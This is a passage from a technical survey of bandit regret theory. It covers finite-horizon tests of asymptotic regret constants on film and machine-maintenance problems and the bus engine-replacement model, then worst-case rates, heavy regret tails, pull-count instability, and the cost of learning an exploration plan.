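| Using a rival 0.02 above the best mean instead of the limiting rival | −0.24 to −0.36 |
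| Assuming consistency and letting T tend to infinity | −0.77 to −0.87 |

The largest positive contribution is evidence that the algorithm collects but the expected share of pulls does not reflect. In the calculation above, 200 pulls provide 4.96 of evidence against the rival with mean 0.61, but the shares of 2% and 50% account for only 0.60. The last row compares the evidence the proof requires in the limit with what it requires given the algorithm's actual behaviour. This contribution is larger than the whole shortfall below 1, so the asymptotic requirement is too strict at this horizon. Consistency gives no numerical guarantee at a fixed T, so Balsubramani could not separate the effect of consistency from that of the limit.

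The finite-horizon inequality has the opposite weakness. Using each algorithm's own behaviour on the rivals, it gives a lower bound of only 16% to 37% of the observed pulls. Balsubramani also studied simpler two-film problems that can be calculated exactly, in which the algorithm already knows the better film's mean. In these problems, the full distribution of the number of pulls preserves at least 82% of the evidence at T = 3,000, so much of the loss comes from reducing that distribution to its average.

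Another way to bound the error probabilities of a test between the two instances uses the Bhattacharyya divergence, −ln ∫ √(dP dP′), where P and P′ are the laws of the history in the two instances. For closely spaced arms and a fixed number of pulls, this improves the exponent in a standard bound by a factor of about two, but for KL-UCB and Thompson sampling the factor falls to between 1.03 and 1.40 by T = 3,000. These algorithms stop pulling an arm once the evidence against it reaches about ln t, so the total evidence varies little between runs and the two bounds have nearly the same exponent.

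### Measurements on two decision processes

Balsubramani ran the same comparison on a textbook four-state maintenance problem, using 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps. Doing nothing when the machine shows major deterioration is the only mistake with a finite confusion cost. UCRL2 had about 83 times the limiting regret, while IMED-RL and PSRL stayed below the limit throughout.

Of the two better algorithms, IMED-RL had a transported fraction for that mistake of 0.70 at the end, and it was still rising. PSRL's rose until about step 160 and then fell to 0.41. A consistent algorithm's fraction must eventually reach at least 1, so PSRL's low regret over this period does not show that it explores enough in the long run.

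Balsubramani then changed the consequences of doing nothing so that it became the best action by 2% of the original gap. IMED-RL still chose an overhaul, the old best action, in 23% of visits to major deterioration, and PSRL did so in 30%. The asymptotic argument assumes this share is close to zero. As with the films, the combined effect of consistency and the limit, −0.93 for IMED-RL and −0.95 for PSRL, is larger than the whole shortfall below 1.

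The other process is Rust's model of engine replacement, fitted to data from a fleet of city buses. The states are 18 mileage ranges of 25,000 miles each, and the operator must replace the engine in the highest range. The optimal policy replaces the engine once it reaches 375,000 miles. The regret constant is 1.965, and multiplying it by the natural logarithm of one million gives a limiting figure of about 27 at one million steps.

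A fixed policy that always replaces the engine one range too late stays below the limiting figure for the first 790,000 steps. Low regret is therefore no evidence of learning at those horizons, and Balsubramani compared the algorithms at one million steps:

- IMED-RL had 0.281 times the limit and replaced the engine at the optimal mileage in all 500 runs. Most of its regret came from trying a replacement once in each low range, which the constant does not count because those mistakes have infinite confusion cost.
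- UCRL2 never replaced the engine before it had to and had 4.87 times the limit. Its confidence intervals would make keeping the engine look better until about a billion steps.
- PSRL with a uniform prior behaved in the same way. It never tried an early replacement, so its beliefs about the result stayed at the prior, which spreads the next state evenly over all 18 ranges. With the true transitions for keeping the engine, a draw from that prior makes replacement look better with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁸ each time PSRL plans.

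A weaker prior led most PSRL runs to try at least one early replacement but barely lowered the regret.

### Worst-case guarantees

For a fixed instance, the regret constant becomes relevant as T grows. A worst-case guarantee instead covers the hardest instance at each horizon T. The background section gave a lower bound of order √(KT) on the regret for that instance, where K is the number of arms.

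The asymptotic formula cannot provide such a guarantee because it grows without limit as the gaps shrink. Suppose one Gaussian arm is best, the other K − 1 arms trail it by Δ, and all have variance 1. The leading term is 2(K − 1)(ln T)/Δ, but the regret cannot exceed ΔT. The two are equal at Δ = √(2(K − 1)(ln T)/T), where both are of order √(KT ln T). With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, both equal about 1,290, while √(KT) is about 316.

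According to *Bandit Allocational Instability* (2026), several classic algorithms, including UCB1, have nearly optimal rates by both standards. However, UCB1 does not attain the exact regret constant. MOSS (2009) removes the extra logarithm from the worst-case rate by shrinking an arm's bonus to zero once the arm has T/K pulls. KL-UCB-switch uses the KL-UCB index for arms with few pulls and the MOSS index for the others. It attains both the regret constant and the √(KT) rate for all rewards between 0 and 1, so the two aims are compatible for independent arms.

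### Rare but very large regret

An algorithm that minimises expected regret can still have very large regret with small probability. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies algorithms that attain the regret constant for a one-parameter exponential family. For Gaussian rewards with known variance, Fan and Glynn show that the probability of regret above x is roughly 1/x, for x between any small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The tail therefore resembles that of a Cauchy distribution, cut off at the horizon.

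The proof uses a rival instance in which the best arm has become worse. Let the two highest means be μ₁ and μ₂, and let the rival lower μ₁ to some z below μ₂. Write d(x, y) for the KL divergence from the law with mean x to the law with mean y. On the rival, an optimal algorithm pulls arm 1 only about (ln T)/d(z, μ₂) times. On the true instance, the probability that this many rewards look as if their mean were z is about

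exp(−d(z, μ₁) · (ln T)/d(z, μ₂)) = T^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂)).

When this happens, the algorithm stops pulling the best arm for most of the run. For Gaussian rewards, the ratio of the two divergences approaches 1 as z falls, which gives a probability of about 1/T.

For Bernoulli rewards, z cannot go below 0. In the running example, the ratio at z = 0 is ln(0.4)/ln(0.5) ≈ 1.32. At 10,000 rounds, T^(−1.32) is about 5 in a million, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the Gaussian case. These figures include only the power of T, not slower-growing factors. The ratio approaches 1 for Bernoulli arms too as the two best means get closer.

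An event with probability 1/T and regret proportional to T adds only a constant to the expected regret, so an algorithm can match the lower bound's coefficient of ln T without preventing it. But the same event adds a term proportional to T to the second moment. For Gaussian arms, the standard deviation of the regret therefore grows at least roughly like √T, even though the mean grows like ln T.

### Choosing the wrong class

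An algorithm tuned to the regret constant has little protection if the assumed class of reward distributions is wrong. Fan and Glynn run KL-UCB designed for Gaussian rewards with variance σ² on two arms whose actual variance is σ₀². The probability of abandoning the best arm becomes about T^(−σ²/σ₀²) instead of about 1/T. If the actual variance is larger than assumed, the expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(1−σ²/σ₀²), which is √T when the actual variance is twice the assumed one. Correlation between successive rewards of the same arm similarly harms performance, even if each reward has the correct distribution.

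More exploration reduces both problems. Suppose the designer wants the probability of spending a fixed share of the run on a suboptimal arm to be at most about T^(−(1+b)) on every instance. The proof of the lower bound then requires evidence of (1 + b) ln T instead of ln T, so Fan and Glynn get

lim inf E[Nₐ(T)] / ln T ≥ (1 + b)/K(νₐ, μ*).

With b = 1, the leading term for the running example doubles from 60 to 120. KL-UCB can achieve the lighter tail by multiplying the evidence it requires by 1 + b. For Gaussian rewards, this change is the same as designing KL-UCB for a variance of (1 + b)σ², so it also protects against an actual variance up to that value.

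### Unpredictable numbers of pulls

An algorithm can have low average regret and still choose the arms in different proportions from run to run. This matters in a clinical trial, for example, where the number of pulls of each arm is the number of patients who receive that treatment.

Wang, Ye and Zhong (2026), in *Toward the Optimal Regret–Instability Trade-off in Multi-Armed Bandits*, define instability as the largest standard deviation of any arm's final number of pulls. They take the worst case over instances for both regret and instability, and prove that

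worst-case regret × worst-case instability ≥ C · T^(3/2).

The constant C does not depend on T or the number of arms. The theorem covers reward distributions with bounded means and sub-Gaussian tails, and excludes only algorithms whose worst-case regret is above a certain fraction of T. An algorithm with regret of order √(KT) must have instability of at least order T/√K. An algorithm that pulls the arms in a fixed rotation has no instability, but its regret is proportional to T.

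The SLE-UCB algorithm lets the designer choose a point between these extremes. After n pulls of an arm, its index is the lowest upper confidence bound the arm has had so far, plus λ ln(T/n), so the index can only fall as the arm gets more pulls. The λ ln(T/n) term also keeps the indices for different values of n apart, which limits how much one unusual reward can change the final pull counts. A larger λ makes the counts more predictable but raises the regret guarantee. The product of the two guarantees matches the lower bound up to a factor of log K.

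The theorem does not restrict the regret constant on a fixed instance, because the worst instance can change with T. It applies to algorithms that attain the √(KT) rate, such as KL-UCB-switch, so algorithms that are optimal by both regret standards have highly variable pull counts on some instances.

### The cost of finding the right exploration plan

With structured arms, an algorithm may need to learn which arms to explore before it can benefit from a small regret constant. Wagenmaker and Foster construct an example with A ordinary arms and N "revealing" arms that always give zero reward. Pulling one particular revealing arm shows the identity of the best ordinary arm with probability at least 0.9, while pulling any of the others shows the identity of a random arm. If the algorithm knew which revealing arm to use, it could identify the best ordinary arm in a few pulls. The regret constant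 therefore stays below a fixed number, whereas without the revealing arms it would be of order A/Δ.

In the worst case, however, the algorithm must try about N revealing arms before it finds the useful one. Neither the regret constant nor the worst-case rate √(AT) includes the regret from this search.

Wagenmaker and Foster measure it with the Allocation-Estimation Coefficient. For a given reference model, we choose an exploration plan and a way of collecting data to minimize the number of observations needed to rule out every model for which the plan is far from optimal. The coefficient is this minimum number. The models to be ruled out can have the same best arm as the reference model, so they aren't necessarily confusing instances. In the example, the coefficient is of order N when N is large enough.

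The lower-order terms in the regret bound of their algorithm, AE², depend mainly on this coefficient. They also prove a converse: until ln T roughly reaches a version of the coefficient, no algorithm can both stay within twice the optimal leading term on every instance and reliably find a nearly optimal plan. In the example, an algorithm with so little regret can make only about ln T pulls of suboptimal arms, and all N revealing arms are suboptimal. With N = 100, ignoring constants, trying them all takes about e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ rounds.

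The converse concerns learning the plan, which an algorithm may not need to do to have low expected regret. Wagenmaker and Foster show that it must do so if the second moment of its regret is also suitably bounded. They leave open whether algorithms with heavy regret tails, like those that Fan and Glynn study, can avoid the start-up regret. It is also open whether an algorithm can have AE²'s guarantees and still achieve regret of order √T before it has learned the plan.

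### When no finite constant exists

The first step of the procedure fails if the regret constant is infinite. This happens in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026), where each arm has a hidden state that affects its rewards. The learner sees only the rewards, and its regret is relative to always playing the arm with the highest long-run average reward.

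The rival instance gives a suboptimal arm a probability ε, at each pull, of moving to a state that pays the maximum reward of 1 forever. This makes the arm the best, but its rewards look the same as before until that move. Each pull provides only about ε of evidence against the rival, so a consistent algorithm needs about (ln T)/ε pulls to rule it out. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, regret must grow faster than log T. The proof assumes that the algorithm rarely switches arms and that the best arm is unique and has an average reward below 1.

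At a fixed horizon, most of these confusing instances are irrelevant. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and T = 10,000, the formula requires about 9.2 million pulls, far more than the whole run. Even a learner that always pulled the altered arm would have only a 1% chance of reaching the rewarding state during the run.

The paper's algorithm, UCB-NOM, has regret of order f(T)² log T, where f can grow arbitrarily slowly. If the designer knows a bound on how much an arm's starting state can change its total reward, the regret is of order log T. Such a bound excludes rivals with very small ε, because starting in their rewarding state would increase total reward by order 1/ε compared with starting elsewhere.
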